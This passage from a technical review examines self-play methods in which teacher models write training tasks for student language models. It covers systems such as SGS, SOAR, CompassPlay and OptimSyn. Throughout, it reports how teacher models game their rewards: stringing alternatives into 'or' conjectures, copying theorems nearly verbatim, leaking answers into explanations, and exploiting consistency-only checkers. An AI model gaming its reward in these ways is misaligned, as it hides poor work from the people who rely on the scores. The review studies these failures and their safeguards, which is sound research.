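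OpenSIR gives the most credit for difficulty when the solver's agreement is 70%, and none when it is below 50% or above 90%. Kwan and colleagues also tried minimums below 50%, and had GPT-5 answer 300 problems from each version.

| Minimum agreement | Labels matching GPT-5 | GPT-5's solve rate | Student's mathematics average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71% | 90% | 29.6 |
| 30% | 52% | 81% | 27.8 |
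| 10% | 42% | 78% | 26.0 |

With a minimum of 10%, the reward peaks at an even split, as R-Zero's does, and nearly all of the student's improvement disappears. The questions become a little harder for GPT-5, but the labels become much less reliable. This is the best evidence here against aiming for an even split, because nothing else in the system changed.

A label can differ from GPT-5's answer even when the question is sound. Human annotators found that 47 of 50 problems from late in OpenSIR's training were valid, so many mismatches at the 50% minimum may be wrong labels on sound questions. The higher minimum also discourages sound questions that the student finds hard. Kwan and colleagues give the example of problems on geometric series, which the student kept getting wrong because it struggled with exponents.

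A similar problem arises in tool use, where a model has to call software functions with the right inputs. *Tool-R0* (2026) is one of several attempts to teach this through self-play. In *Skill Self-Play*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) warn that rewarding medium difficulty alone often leads the teacher to write ill-posed or unsolvable tasks. They therefore give the difficulty reward only to tasks that have the correct format and pass programmed checks for their type. The student's attempts must also produce a single most common answer that matches the teacher's.

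The requirement for matching answers helps with the yes-or-no case. If teacher and student both guess, a question passes about 38% of the time with ten attempts. The requirement can reject a sound question when the teacher is right and most of the student's answers are wrong, and it will accept an error that both models share.

On two tool-use benchmarks, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged 60.2 before training, 64.1 with ordinary self-play and 66.7 with Skill Self-Play. The ordinary version already filtered tasks after the teacher wrote them. Skill Self-Play also has a library of instructions and examples for different types of task, which it updates during training, so the 2.6-point difference doesn't show how much the gate contributed. The clearest evidence for the whole system comes from logic puzzles, where ordinary self-play produced too few valid tasks for training to start.

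Another possible remedy is to measure disagreement among several different students. One student's own mistakes would then have less influence, and models with different training might be less likely to give the same wrong answer. But any group of students could disagree about a question with no answer. R-Zero's experiments compare separate and shared weights for teacher and student, with only one student in each case, so they don't show whether using several would help.

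### A checker trained on its own votes

Majority voting is harder when answers are sentences, because two correct answers may have different wording. *SPELL* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) handles this by using one model to write questions and reference answers from long documents, answer the questions, and check whether its answers mean the same as the references. When checking, the model gives eight verdicts on each answer, and training rewards every verdict that agrees with the majority.

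This reward measures the checker's consistency, not its accuracy. A checker that accepted everything would be perfectly consistent and receive the maximum reward. The evaluator in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* had a similar weakness.

SPELL limits the risk by comparing the checker's majority verdict with a simple rule that looks for the reference answer in the student's text. It trains the checker on cases where the two agree and on a limited number of conflicts. The student's reward is less protected, because it is 1 if either the rule or the checker accepts the answer. When the rule rejects an answer, the checker can still get a correct paraphrase rewarded, but it can do the same for a wrong answer.

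The teacher can take a shortcut too, by writing questions that the model can answer without the documents. SPELL discards these questions and penalizes the teacher 0.5 for each one.

In the main tests, the system improved the score of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a strong reasoning model, by 2.0 points on questions about long documents, while reinforcement learning on a fixed set of questions from a stronger model did not improve it. These scores are evidence that the combination of roles and safeguards works, but they don't measure how accurate the checker's verdicts were.

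### Answers from documents and examples from people

In SPICE, the teacher reads a passage from a collection of 20,000 documents, writes a question and extracts the answer from the passage, which the student can't see. The label no longer depends on the student's vote because it comes from the passage. However, the teacher can still misread the passage, and SPICE counts any question in the right format as valid.

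Liu and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B-Base's score on their benchmarks rose from 35.8 to 44.9, and that it improved less without the documents. Yu, Liang and colleagues compared SPICE with R-Zero using the same model, and SPICE scored 51.4 to R-Zero's 48.2. Some of this advantage may come from facts in the documents rather than better labels.

Grounding only partly fixes the problem with split answers. SPICE's reward is also highest when the student is right half the time, but it falls slowly on either side. If the student can only guess among four options, it is right 25% of the time and the question gets a reward of 0.82. A question with an 80% solve rate gets 0.67. The harm is probably smaller than in R-Zero, because the student trains towards an answer from the document rather than its own guess.

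R-Few, by Yu, Liang and colleagues, instead adds a small set of human-labelled questions. The teacher gets zero to five of them as examples before writing each question. The examples are meant to keep the teacher's questions from drifting, while its reward stays the same as R-Zero's. The student trains on both the teacher's questions and the human-labelled ones, with extra weight on the human-labelled ones.

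| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few with 1% of the human-labelled set | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few with 5% | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| The full human-labelled set, without self-play | 54.3 | 56.0 |

The full set has 232,000 questions, so 5% is still about 11,600. Because the student also trains on these questions directly, the scores don't show how much of the gain came from the teacher writing better questions.

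Human labels can also come after self-play. Huang and colleagues further trained the student from each R-Zero iteration on human-labelled mathematics problems. Training the original Qwen3-4B-Base on those problems gave an average score of 49.0. Starting from R-Zero's second iteration raised this to 51.3, but starting from the third gave only 49.6, even though the third iteration had the best score before the extra training.

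## Theorem conjectures with and without a quality judge

Wrong labels built up in R-Zero because nobody checked the answers. A teacher that writes theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, avoids this problem because the student trains only on proofs that the checker has accepted. But the theorems can still become useless. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained such a teacher with and without a learned judge of its theorems.

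Provers need invented theorems because they can learn almost nothing from hard existing ones, which they rarely prove. In *STP*, Dong and Ma (2025) counted 131 correct proofs among 2.5 million attempts at theorems that their student had not yet proved. By contrast, the student could prove at least 47% of the theorems that their teacher invented. They trained the teacher on the invented theorems that the student proved in at most a quarter of its attempts. They expected the teacher to write artificially hard theorems with complicated conclusions, so they discarded the 20% of this training set whose proofs were shortest relative to the statement.

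### One round of Self-Guided Self-Play

Bailey and colleagues' system, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), starts with three copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model that already writes Lean proofs. One copy is the student, another is the teacher, and the third, called the Guide, judges the teacher's theorems. The Guide's weights stay fixed throughout the run. Before the run, the researchers fine-tuned the Guide on 2,048 verdicts from GPT-4.1 mini, because the original model gave its verdicts in the right format only 55% of the time. This may also have taught the Guide some of GPT-4.1 mini's judgement.

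The aim is to prove as many as possible of 3,323 target theorems, which range from school to undergraduate level. In each round, the teacher reads each target the student has not yet proved and writes one simpler theorem, a conjecture, that should help prove it. The student attempts every target and every conjecture eight times, and Lean checks the attempts. The student then trains on its correct proofs, except those of theorems it proved in more than half of its attempts.

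The teacher's reward for a conjecture is the product of a solve-rate term and the Guide's score. The solve-rate term is zero if the student never proved the conjecture, or if the conjecture's solve rate is among the highest 30% in the batch. Otherwise it is 1 minus the solve rate. The Guide's score runs from 0 to 8:

score = relevance to the target (0 to 5) + simplicity of the conclusion (0 to 2) + 1 if there are no redundant premises

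The score is automatically 0 if the conclusion joins several unrelated statements with "or", or hides its main claim in nested logic. Some possible conjectures would earn:

| Conjecture | Proved in | Solve-rate term | Guide's score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple and very useful for the target | 2 of 8 attempts | 0.75 | 8 | 6 |
| Simple but unrelated to the target | 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 4 | 3.5 |
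| A string of unrelated alternatives | 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 0 | 0 |
| Simple and very useful, but too hard | 0 of 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

If the solve-rate term were the whole reward, the second and third conjectures would both score higher than the first. The rubric is strict about complicated conclusions but fairly lenient about relevance, since a tidy theorem unrelated to the target still gets half marks.

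### The gain over training without a teacher

The main run went through the targets more than 230 times and produced over six billion tokens. For comparison, Bailey and colleagues trained the same student on the targets alone, using the best of three reinforcement learning methods that they had tuned for the purpose. They measured the cumulative solve rate, the share of targets that the student had proved at least once, and fitted a curve to it:

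solve rate after C outputs = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting rate, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches as training continues. M sets where the curve is halfway to the ceiling, and B sets how steeply it rises.

The fitted ceiling was 7% higher with SGS than with the targets alone, and SGS passed the targets-only ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds. It overtook STP after about a million outputs.

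Two other comparisons are less impressive than they sound. SGS proved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets left unproved by the student trained on targets alone, but it used eight million outputs and that student used four million. A second run without a teacher would probably also have proved a few theorems that the first one missed. After 6.3 million outputs, the SGS student had also proved more targets than the 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved in four attempts at each. But the student, a much smaller model, had attempted and trained on these targets for about 200 rounds, whereas the larger model had not trained on them.

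### What the teacher wrote without the Guide

Bailey and colleagues repeated the run with the solve-rate term as the teacher's only reward. After about four million outputs, the teacher began to write many more conjectures that the student could both prove and learn from. The student had more training data than in the full system but proved fewer targets.

Without the Guide, the teacher's conjectures became long lists of alternatives. Nearly all of them eventually had a conclusion of the form "A or B", compared with fewer than 10% of the targets, and their conclusions grew to almost ten times the length of the targets' conclusions. For one target about the sides of a triangle, the full system's teacher wrote a related theorem that assumed an order for the side lengths, an assumption that a proof by cases would need. The teacher without the Guide wrote a convoluted string of alternatives for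 the same target.

The solve-rate term probably encourages this because an "or" statement is true if any one of its parts is true. Suppose the student can prove A in seven of eight attempts. As a conjecture, A earns at most 0.125. The teacher then adds three alternatives that the student can't prove. If the student tries one of the four at random on each attempt, it succeeds about 22% of the time, and the conjecture earns 0.64 on average. A is as easy to prove as before, so the student mostly practices finding the provable part of a list, which few of the targets require.

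The teacher's prompt contained a different target each time, so its conjectures could still differ in subject while their form became less varied. Counting topics therefore might not have revealed the problem.

### How much the Guide contributed

The researchers also tried a teacher whose weights never changed and one that trained without seeing the targets. Neither run used the Guide.

| Version | Teacher sees the target | Teacher trains | Guide | Targets proved |
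|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Yes | Yes | Yes | Most; fitted ceiling 67.1% |
| Without the Guide | Yes | Yes | No | Fewer; fitted ceiling 65.5% |
| Frozen teacher | Yes | No | No | Fewer still, but more than with no teacher |
| Teacher without targets | No | Yes | No | No more than with no teacher |

The first two ceilings differ by only 1.6 points. When Bailey and colleagues refitted the full system's curve to 100 random halves of its data, the ceiling had a standard deviation of 1.1%, and they advise caution about differences smaller than that. The gap is larger, but both ceilings are estimates. If each has an independent error of 1.1 points, their difference has a typical error of about 1.6 points, as large as the gap itself. Removing the last 30% of the data also lowered the full system's ceiling by 1.6%. None of these checks measures how much the result would vary between training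 runs.

The measured results favour the Guide more clearly, since the full system was ahead at every point in training, but an early lead in a cumulative count tends to last. The lead also began before the teacher's output deteriorated, so preventing that deterioration can't fully explain it. The Guide may have made the early conjectures more relevant, or the full system may have been lucky. The evidence that the Guide changed what the teacher wrote is much stronger than the evidence that it raised the most the student could eventually achieve.

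Showing the teacher the targets mattered more than the Guide did. Without them, the teacher was prompted for any interesting theorem from a random area of mathematics. It learned to write many that were difficult for the student, but these didn't help with the targets at all. The run without the Guide differed only in showing the teacher a target, and it did substantially better than training with no teacher. If the 7% gain in the ceiling is in percentage points, the Guide accounts for less than a quarter of it.

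Giving the teacher a different target for each conjecture also makes it harder for one theorem to be the best answer every time. To keep their teacher from settling on one kind of conjecture, Dong and Ma reweighted its training data so that the mix of subjects resembled that of the unproved theorems.

Freezing the teacher prevented reward hacking, but the frozen teacher still did worse than the trained teacher, which hacked its reward. The frozen teacher's conjectures stayed the same while the student improved, so the student soon found most of them too easy and had fewer useful ones left to learn from. The trained teacher kept adjusting to the student and probably did much of its good work before its conjectures deteriorated.

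These results don't show whether the poor conjectures made the student worse at anything. A cumulative solve rate can't fall, because a target the student has proved still counts even if the student can no longer prove it. At most, the results show that the student made slower progress.

### What the proof checker could not prevent

Lean accepted every proof that the student trained on, including those of the convoluted conjectures. Lean checks whether a proof establishes its theorem, but not whether the theorem is worth proving. Similarly, correct labels did not make the examples in the threshold case useful.

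Checking the teacher's tasks still prevents a worse failure, a collapse in the student's accuracy. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the reward from the "gate", the rule that decides which of the teacher's tasks enter the training data. The student predicted the output of short Python programs and was right about 14% of the time before training. The gate admitted a program only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. With the gate, accuracy reached 67% to 71%, even when the student's reward came from agreement among its own answers. Without it, accuracy fell below 1% under every reward tested, including one based on the program's real output, because the training data filled with programs with ambiguous output.

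A gate that lets through some of the failed programs can do the same damage. With agreement as the reward, accuracy was 65% when the gate let through 20% of them and 0.4% when it let through 40%.

In SGS, Lean is a strict gate of this kind, with or without the Guide, so the student kept proving new targets after the conjectures had degenerated. But a gate can't ensure that the tasks remain useful. Even in Pu and colleagues' stable runs, fewer than 1% of the teacher's programs eventually qualified for the training data, and learning stopped.

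In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) explain why counting proved theorems is a poor measure of progress. They treat theorems as points in a network and link two theorems if every prover in a given class has nearly the same success rate on both. If the network is well enough connected, a teacher that moves at random from each theorem to its neighbours can make the number of provable theorems grow exponentially. But the new theorems could all be ever longer exercises in arithmetic. Chen and Li therefore also count the theorems within a few steps of those the student can prove. If two students each prove six theorems, the one whose theorems are spread over two regions of the network has more new theorems within reach. They note that the teacher in Minimo, an earlier system that learned mathematics from axioms, also wrote longer conjectures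 instead of deeper ones.

*CompassPlay* (2026) found a different shortcut on the same 3,323 targets. Its teacher wrote conjectures from theorems that the student had already proved, and received a higher reward if training on the conjecture would change the student's weights in the same direction as training on the original theorem. The easiest way to match that direction was to copy the theorem. By the 75th round, 96% of the conjectures that qualified for a reward were near-copies, and an audit of an earlier round found that 77.5% were identical to the original apart from the names. Lean had verified proofs for all of them. Copying would not have worked in SGS, because its teacher starts from unproved targets, and a copy that the student can't prove gets no reward.

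### The Guide as a limit on the teacher

Training can easily end up optimizing for a learned judge's score, as it did in RePro when the teacher had no other reward. The Guide's average score, by contrast, started high because the prompt already led the teacher to write relevant and fairly simple conjectures, and it stayed high throughout the run. The teacher's reward increased mostly through the solve-rate term. The Guide mainly served to cut the reward if the teacher made conjectures harder by making them convoluted.

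The way the reward is calculated helps explain this. If a conjecture has a Guide score of 7 out of 8, a better score can raise its reward by at most a seventh. Making the conjecture harder, so that the student proves it in one of eight attempts instead of six, raises the reward from 1.75 to 6.1. The teacher therefore gains little by searching for text that the Guide overrates, while a conjecture whose score falls to zero earns no reward. If the first conjectures had scored 2 out of 8, the teacher could have gained much more by exploiting the same judge's errors.

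In a small experiment that fits this explanation, *CompassPlay* multiplied the reward by a novelty factor to stop the copying. The factor is 1 minus the share of words and symbols that the conjecture and the original have in common. Near-copies fell below 0.5%. Compared with an ordinary solve-rate reward, and averaged over much of the run, the student had proved 13.6 more targets with the novelty factor and 7.9 fewer when novelty was the only reward. These results only suggest that novelty is useful as a limit on another reward but works poorly by itself, because the differences are a few targets among roughly 2,000 and each version was run once.

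The share of conjectures with "or" in the conclusion and the average length of conclusions both stayed near their levels in the targets, which suggests that the conjectures stayed sound. Neither measure depends on the Guide's scores, but both track faults that the rubric describes. A teacher that had learned to write neat, plausible conjectures of no use to the student would also have stayed near the target levels on both.

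Before the main experiments, Bailey and colleagues did a long trial run, repeatedly read the teacher's conjectures, and revised the rubric in the Guide's prompt to mark down the flaws they found. They report that the details of this prompt greatly affect what the teacher writes. The rubric's automatic zero for unrelated alternatives matches the failure in the run without the Guide almost exactly. The main run therefore tested a judge that people had already corrected against a similar teacher, and it doesn't show that a model given a plausible first draft of the rubric would have worked as well.

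The Guide's weights were fixed, so its standards also could not change with the teacher's output, as they might have if one model had filled both roles and kept training.

### When the student becomes too predictable

Even with a good judge, the teacher can also stop learning because of how the student trains. Bailey and colleagues updated the student in SGS with CISPO, which, like GRPO, compares attempts within a group. The student's entropy fell quickly, so its eight attempts at a theorem became nearly the same, and it tended to prove the theorem in all eight or in none.

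The teacher gets no reward when all eight attempts fail, because the solve-rate term is zero by rule, or when all eight succeed, because the term is 1 − 1 = 0. Multiplying by the Guide's score still gives zero, so good and bad conjectures get the same reward in these cases. The teacher's reward failed to improve, and the student's fitted ceiling was essentially the same as with CISPO and no teacher.

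The main run trained the student only on correct proofs of theorems that it solved in at most half of its attempts, and this method kept the student's entropy stable. The conjectures seem to have helped, because entropy fell when the student trained by the same method on the targets alone. A student whose proof attempts vary gives the teacher informative rewards, and the teacher's conjectures in turn help keep those attempts varied. Bailey and colleagues think CISPO could still work with an entropy bonus or a KL penalty on the student.

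### Harder targets

Bailey and colleagues expect that a frozen Guide won't be enough for the hardest problems, because the kind of conjecture that helps will change as the student improves and a fixed rubric can't adjust. They propose training the Guide on the student's results, for instance by giving high marks to conjectures whose targets the student soon proved.

The main run provides some evidence that such marks would be informative. For the last 300 targets the student proved, it trained on a target's conjectures more often as it came closer to proving that target. This could be because the conjectures were useful, but it could also be because the student was improving for other reasons, since it would usually prove the simpler version of a theorem before the full one. A Guide trained on these results could learn to reward conjectures that accompany progress without causing it.

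## Rewarding the teacher for the student's measured progress

The Guide's marks were predictions about which conjectures would help the student. Sundaram and colleagues measured that help directly in a system called SOAR, which rewards the teacher based on the student's accuracy on real problems. SOAR doesn't use a judge to read the questions or a program to check the answers.

SOAR is designed for problems that are too hard for a model to learn from directly, because reinforcement learning needs at least an occasional correct attempt to reinforce. A model that can't solve a difficult calculus problem may still be able to write easy exercises on the chain rule, and a student model trained on those may start to solve the harder problem occasionally.

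### Two nested loops

The teacher and student start as copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The outer loop trains the teacher. At each step, the teacher writes 256 question-and-answer pairs, and the system divides them into four datasets of 64. The inner loop trains a student on one dataset by reinforcement learning, with ten updates of eight questions each, so the student sees each question a little more than once on average. The student then answers 64 real problems, which the teacher never sees. The dataset's reward is the student's accuracy after training minus its accuracy before training.

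Ten updates can go well or badly by chance, so four students train separately on each dataset and the reward is their average change. Suppose the student solves one of the 64 problems before training. One step might look like this:

| Dataset | Problems solved by the four students | Reward (percentage points) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 2, 3 | +1.6 | +1.8 |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | −0.3 |
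| C | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 0 | −0.3 |
| D | 0, 0, 1, 1 | −0.8 | −1.3 |

A dataset's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the other three. All 64 pairs in dataset A get the same advantage, +1.8, including any that were useless, so the teacher needs many steps to learn which kinds of question help.

After each step, the student usually returns to its earlier weights. If it always did, the teacher would learn only to help the original student, so SOAR sometimes promotes a trained student to be the new starting point. It does this when the average reward over the last three steps exceeds one percentage point. Of the four students trained on the best current dataset, SOAR promotes the one with the median score, to avoid choosing one that scored well by chance. Later datasets then have to improve on the promoted student. In one run, the reward rose until a promotion around step 27, fell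 because the old questions no longer helped much, and rose again until a second promotion around step 86.

Three steps include 48 student trainings with 64 test problems each, so to meet the threshold of one percentage point, the students together have to give about 31 more correct answers out of 3,072. SOAR keeps the datasets that led to promotions, which contain 128 to 256 "promotion questions" per run.

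### Results on problems the model had failed 128 times

The real problems came from MATH, HARP and OlympiadBench, three collections of competition mathematics. Sundaram and colleagues kept only problems that the model failed in all 128 attempts. They used half of these for training and held back the rest, including 360 MATH problems, for the final test. The study took more than 600 runs.

In most of the final comparisons, a fresh student trained on both the teacher's questions and the hard training problems. Pass@k is the share of test problems that a student solves at least once in k attempts. The ± figures are standard deviations across runs.

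| What the student trained on | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@32 | HARP pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3% | 7.5% | 6.4% |
| Hard problems only | 0.5% | 9.6 ± 2.6% | 8.2 ± 1.0% |
| Also 128 questions from a teacher rewarded for difficulty | 1.0% | 14.1 ± 7.5% | 9.6 ± 2.1% |
| Also 128 questions from SOAR's teacher | 1.6% | 19.1 ± 3.7% | 11.2 ± 1.7% |
| Also SOAR's promotion questions | 1.7% | 18.9 ± 5.3% | 12.3 ± 2.0% |
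| Also 128 ordinary MATH problems | 2.1% | 21.8 ± 0.9% | 11.9 ± 0.9% |

In the paper's main result, the student achieves about four times the pass@1 and twice the pass@32 on MATH, compared with training on the hard problems alone. These multiples are large partly because the baseline is so low. With one attempt at each of the 360 problems, the student would solve about six instead of two.

The untrained model solves 7.5% of problems it had failed 128 times. This is plausible because a problem that it solves on average once in 400 attempts has a 73% chance of surviving the filter, and then an 8% chance of being solved at least once in 32 new attempts. So the filter selected very hard problems, but probably few that were strictly impossible for the model.

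No teacher's reward depended on OlympiadBench. Promotion questions from the MATH runs still raised pass@32 on that benchmark from 6.9% to 10.6%, and those from the HARP runs raised it to 12.0%. The trained teacher was no better than the original model at solving the hard MATH problems itself, so writing useful exercises seems to be a separate skill from solving the problems they lead up to.

### The teacher rewarded for difficulty

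For comparison, Sundaram and colleagues trained three teachers with an intrinsic reward, one that doesn't depend on real problems. They used the solve-rate reward that favours hard questions the student can sometimes answer, and averaged it over each dataset's 64 questions. The rest of the procedure was the same.

On average these teachers still helped, but their results varied much more than those of SOAR's teachers, whose students had similar learning curves. Some produced very effective questions, but one of the three collapsed, and its students made little or no progress on any of the benchmarks.

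One collapse is weak evidence about how often collapses happen. The comparison included three intrinsic teachers and eight SOAR teachers, four for each benchmark. If all eleven had been equally likely to collapse, there would have been a 27% chance that a single collapse involved an intrinsic teacher. On OlympiadBench, the intrinsic teachers' questions gave a pass@32 of 9.1%, about the same as the 9.0% from SOAR's MATH teachers, though SOAR's HARP teachers reached 11.1%.

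The evidence on diversity is stronger. Sundaram and colleagues used the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different concepts in a set of questions. For 128 questions, the score was 34.9 with the untrained teacher, 32.0 and 34.7 with SOAR's MATH and HARP teachers, and 10.8 with the intrinsic teachers. The promotion questions scored 28.3.

The intrinsic reward climbed smoothly throughout training while the questions became more alike. SOAR's reward went up and down, so a developer who looked only at the two reward curves might well have mistaken the intrinsic-reward run for the healthy one.

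The threshold case showed why separate scores lead to this kind of narrowing. SOAR's teacher earns nothing extra for copies unless training on them helps the student. However, the intrinsic teachers had no penalty for repetition, and adding one had improved R-Zero's results. The experiment shows that this difficulty reward narrows the questions when used alone. A version with a diversity term might have come closer to SOAR.

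### Wrong answers that still teach

SOAR's reward does not directly require correct answers, and most of the teacher's answers were wrong. Sundaram and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 check 375 to 384 questions from each source.

| Source of the questions | Well-posed | Correct answer | Student's MATH pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher rewarded for difficulty | 63.5% | 55.5% | 14.1% |
| SOAR's teacher | 70.0% | 36.5% | 19.1% |
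| SOAR's promotion questions | 64.6% | 32.8% | 18.9% |
| Untrained teacher | 53.6% | 23.2% | – |

One question was to find x in f(x) = (x² + 1)/(x − 1), with no value given for f(x), and the answer provided was 2.

The student's training method probably explains why such errors did so little harm. In reinforcement learning, the student earns the full reward only if its answer matches the teacher's. If the student never gives the teacher's wrong answer, every attempt fails and the question changes the student very little. The student can then learn mostly from the third of the questions with correct answers. A wrong answer does more damage if the student sometimes makes the same mistake, since training then reinforces it. Supervised fine-tuning would be riskier because it trains the student on wrong answers as readily as right ones.

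A judge that scored only correctness would have rated the intrinsic teachers' questions well above SOAR's, though they helped students less. The difficulty reward raises correctness regardless of whether the questions teach well, because a question gets no reward unless the student sometimes reaches the same answer as the teacher. Correct answers still have some value. SOAR's training raised the share of its questions with correct answers from 23.2% to 36.5%, and 128 ordinary MATH problems helped students on MATH more than SOAR's questions did. Adding a penalty for wrong answers to SOAR's reward might therefore help.

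Sundaram and colleagues conclude that the structure and coherence of a question matter more than the correctness of its answer. Their figures support the claim about correctness better than the claim about structure and coherence. The promotion questions were well-posed only 1.1 points more often than the intrinsic teachers' questions, which could easily be chance in samples of this size. The threefold difference in diversity, which Sundaram and colleagues also suggest as a cause, explains the students' results more convincingly.

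### Cost, noise and a short horizon

The main objection to SOAR is that one run took 16 to 20 times as much computing as training a fresh student for the final test. Sundaram and colleagues reply that direct training gains little from extra computing. When they gave the student four times as many attempts at each hard MATH problem, pass@32 rose only from 9.6% to 12.4%. This check is useful, but a fourfold increase is well short of the extra computing SOAR used.

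A developer with a few ordinary exercises would not need SOAR for a benchmark like MATH, since 128 of them worked better than SOAR's questions and required no teacher training. Sundaram and colleagues designed the method for cases where nobody has suitable easier problems or knows which would be suitable. On HARP, which is closer to such a case, 128 ordinary problems from the benchmark gave a pass@32 of only 8.7%, and SOAR's questions did about as well as ordinary MATH problems.

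Averaging over four students reduces the noise in the reward, but small changes to the procedure can still stop the teacher from learning. In one variant, the teacher wrote the question first and the answer in a separate turn. Its reward soon levelled off, no run got beyond one promotion, and students' pass@32 on MATH ended between 8.0% and 11.4%, about the same as with no teacher. In a later talk, *Self-improving at the Frontier of Learnability*, Sundaram says that some new results with eight-billion-parameter models show the same trends as the original ones. The open questions listed in the talk include subjects where answers can't be checked.

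A reward measured after ten updates could also favour questions that help briefly and do harm later. Something similar happened with real data when students practised on 128 ordinary MATH problems before moving to hard HARP problems. Their accuracy jumped early and then suddenly fell. A reward measured during the jump would have favoured that order of training. Sundaram and colleagues instead mixed the two kinds of problem for HARP, which was more stable. On MATH, students kept improving after moving from the promotion questions to the hard problems, so the benefit there lasted well beyond the ten updates covered by the reward.

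### Estimating the gain from one example

Influence is a cheaper substitute for SOAR's reward. Thrush and colleagues calculate it exactly through the student's training, but cruder estimates are more common. Li, Yu and Xiong (2024), in *Montessori-Instruct*, trained the student for one step on a single example and measured the change in its loss on a set of reference answers:

influence = loss before the step − loss after the step

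The loss is lower when the student gives the reference answers a higher probability, so a positive influence means the example helped. The teacher, Llama3-8B-Instruct, wrote several instructions from the same prompt. Li and colleagues paired instructions that had helped with ones that had hurt, then trained the teacher on 6,792 such pairs to prefer the helpful ones, using direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs without a separate reward model. The trained teacher then wrote 10,000 examples for a fresh student, Llama3-8B.

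The study also trained a teacher on GPT-4o's scores from 1 to 5, so it is one of the few that directly compare a judge with an estimate of the student's gain. The win rates below compare each student with one taught by the untrained teacher. MT-Bench is a conversation test scored out of 10.

| Signal for training the teacher | AlpacaEval win rate | Win rate corrected for length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
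| None | 50% | 50% | 6.49 |
| GPT-4o's scores | 54.9% | 53.4% | 6.73 |
| Influence | 58.6% | 54.9% | 6.90 |

The student trained using influence did better than the one trained using the judge, but correcting for length removes most of its lead on AlpacaEval, leaving 1.5 points. The two students scored about the same on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The judge was therefore a reasonable proxy here, at least for one round of training on a fixed set of pairs, which gives a teacher much less opportunity to find a judge's errors than hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning would.

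The method added 5.8 seconds of processing per example. A developer can measure influence on a small student and use the resulting teacher for larger students. A teacher trained for a student with 1.1 billion parameters wrote data that improved four students with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

*OptimSyn* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids even the single training step. It compares the direction in which an example would move the student's weights with the direction that would most quickly reduce the loss on a validation set. The closer the two directions, the higher the example's influence.

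The model they train reads a source document and writes a rubric for it, which a much larger fixed model uses to write a question and answer. If the example passes basic checks for format, triviality and safety, the reward is its influence. If it fails, the reward is −0.1. Processing about 20,000 examples took ten hours on eight GPUs. A student model for medicine, trained on the generated examples, improved from 65.9% to 80.7% on PubMedQA, a set of questions about research abstracts. The main comparison is with student models trained on other published datasets, so it does not isolate the effect of the influence reward.

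### How a teacher can exploit an influence estimate

Fan and colleagues tested how well influence predicts results by training students on random subsets of their synthetic data. The subsets' average influence explained 57% of the variation in accuracy with 2,000 examples and 54% with 4,000. At the highest levels of influence, further increases brought little extra accuracy. Reinforcement learning pushes a teacher towards those levels and possibly beyond them, so a correlation measured on random subsets may overstate how reliable the influence estimate is during training.

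If a teacher had learned the reference answers or validation questions in its earlier training, it could raise its influence by copying them, as *CompassPlay*'s teacher copied theorems. A check for identical text would miss close paraphrases. Comparing only directions can also give an example that would barely change the student as high a score as one that would change it a great deal.

Influence estimates of this kind also do not account for repetition, because they score each example separately. Li and colleagues removed near-duplicates before pairing the instructions. They also found that the share of examples with positive influence fell as the student trained, so estimates made at the start become outdated. Influence had failed as a reward in RePro, and SynPro combined it with rewards for quality and faithfulness.

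### Dependence on the reward problems

A teacher rewarded for progress on particular problems may learn to raise the score on those problems alone. SOAR's results are reassuring because its final tests used held-out problems and one benchmark from outside the reward. The evidence for OptimSyn is less clear. Its medical reward used the test questions of MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, and its reported MedQA score rose from 51.5% to 58.8%. Fan and colleagues found less than 1% overlap between the validation data and each benchmark, including MedQA. That is hard to reconcile with their description of the reward unless the reported score comes from different questions. PubMedQA was not part of the reward and improved more, so over-fitting to MedQA can't explain the whole gain.

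The choice of starting material can affect the student's score. When Li and colleagues prompted the teacher with questions from AlpacaEval itself, the student's length-corrected win rate on that test rose from 54.9% to 57.6%. Their reference answers came from GPT-4, and a later GPT-4 model judged the test, so some of the improvement may reflect closer imitation of GPT-4's style.

A grounded reward also doesn't account for anything its test leaves out. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) reports that rewarding tutors only for learning gains gives them no incentive to encourage the learner. SOAR's reward counts correct final answers to hard mathematics problems, so two datasets that raise this count equally earn the same reward, even if one also makes the student worse at easy arithmetic or more confident when it is wrong. OptimSyn's basic checks don't cover whether a medical answer is true, and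 a false one can earn a high reward if it moves the student's weights in the right direction.

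## Teachers that explain: giving away the answer

SOAR's student saw no teacher-written text while attempting the real problems. A teacher that writes explanations is usually tested more directly. A student reads the explanation and then answers the question it was about, so the easiest way for the teacher to pass is to put the answer in the explanation.

### Reinforcement-Learned Teachers

*Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (Cetin, Zhao and Tang, 2025) describes a teacher of this kind, a seven-billion-parameter model trained at Sakana AI. The teacher receives a problem with its correct solution and writes an explanation of how to get from the problem to the solution. Because it doesn't have to solve the problem itself, even its early attempts earn informative rewards.

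A second model of the same size, whose weights stay fixed, plays the student during the teacher's training. The reward is

reward = understanding − 3 × surprise

Understanding is the average log-probability that the student assigns to the tokens of the correct solution, given the question and the explanation. Surprise is the average KL divergence between the teacher's and the student's predictions for each token of the explanation. The teacher has access to the solution when it makes these predictions, while the student has only the question and the explanation so far.

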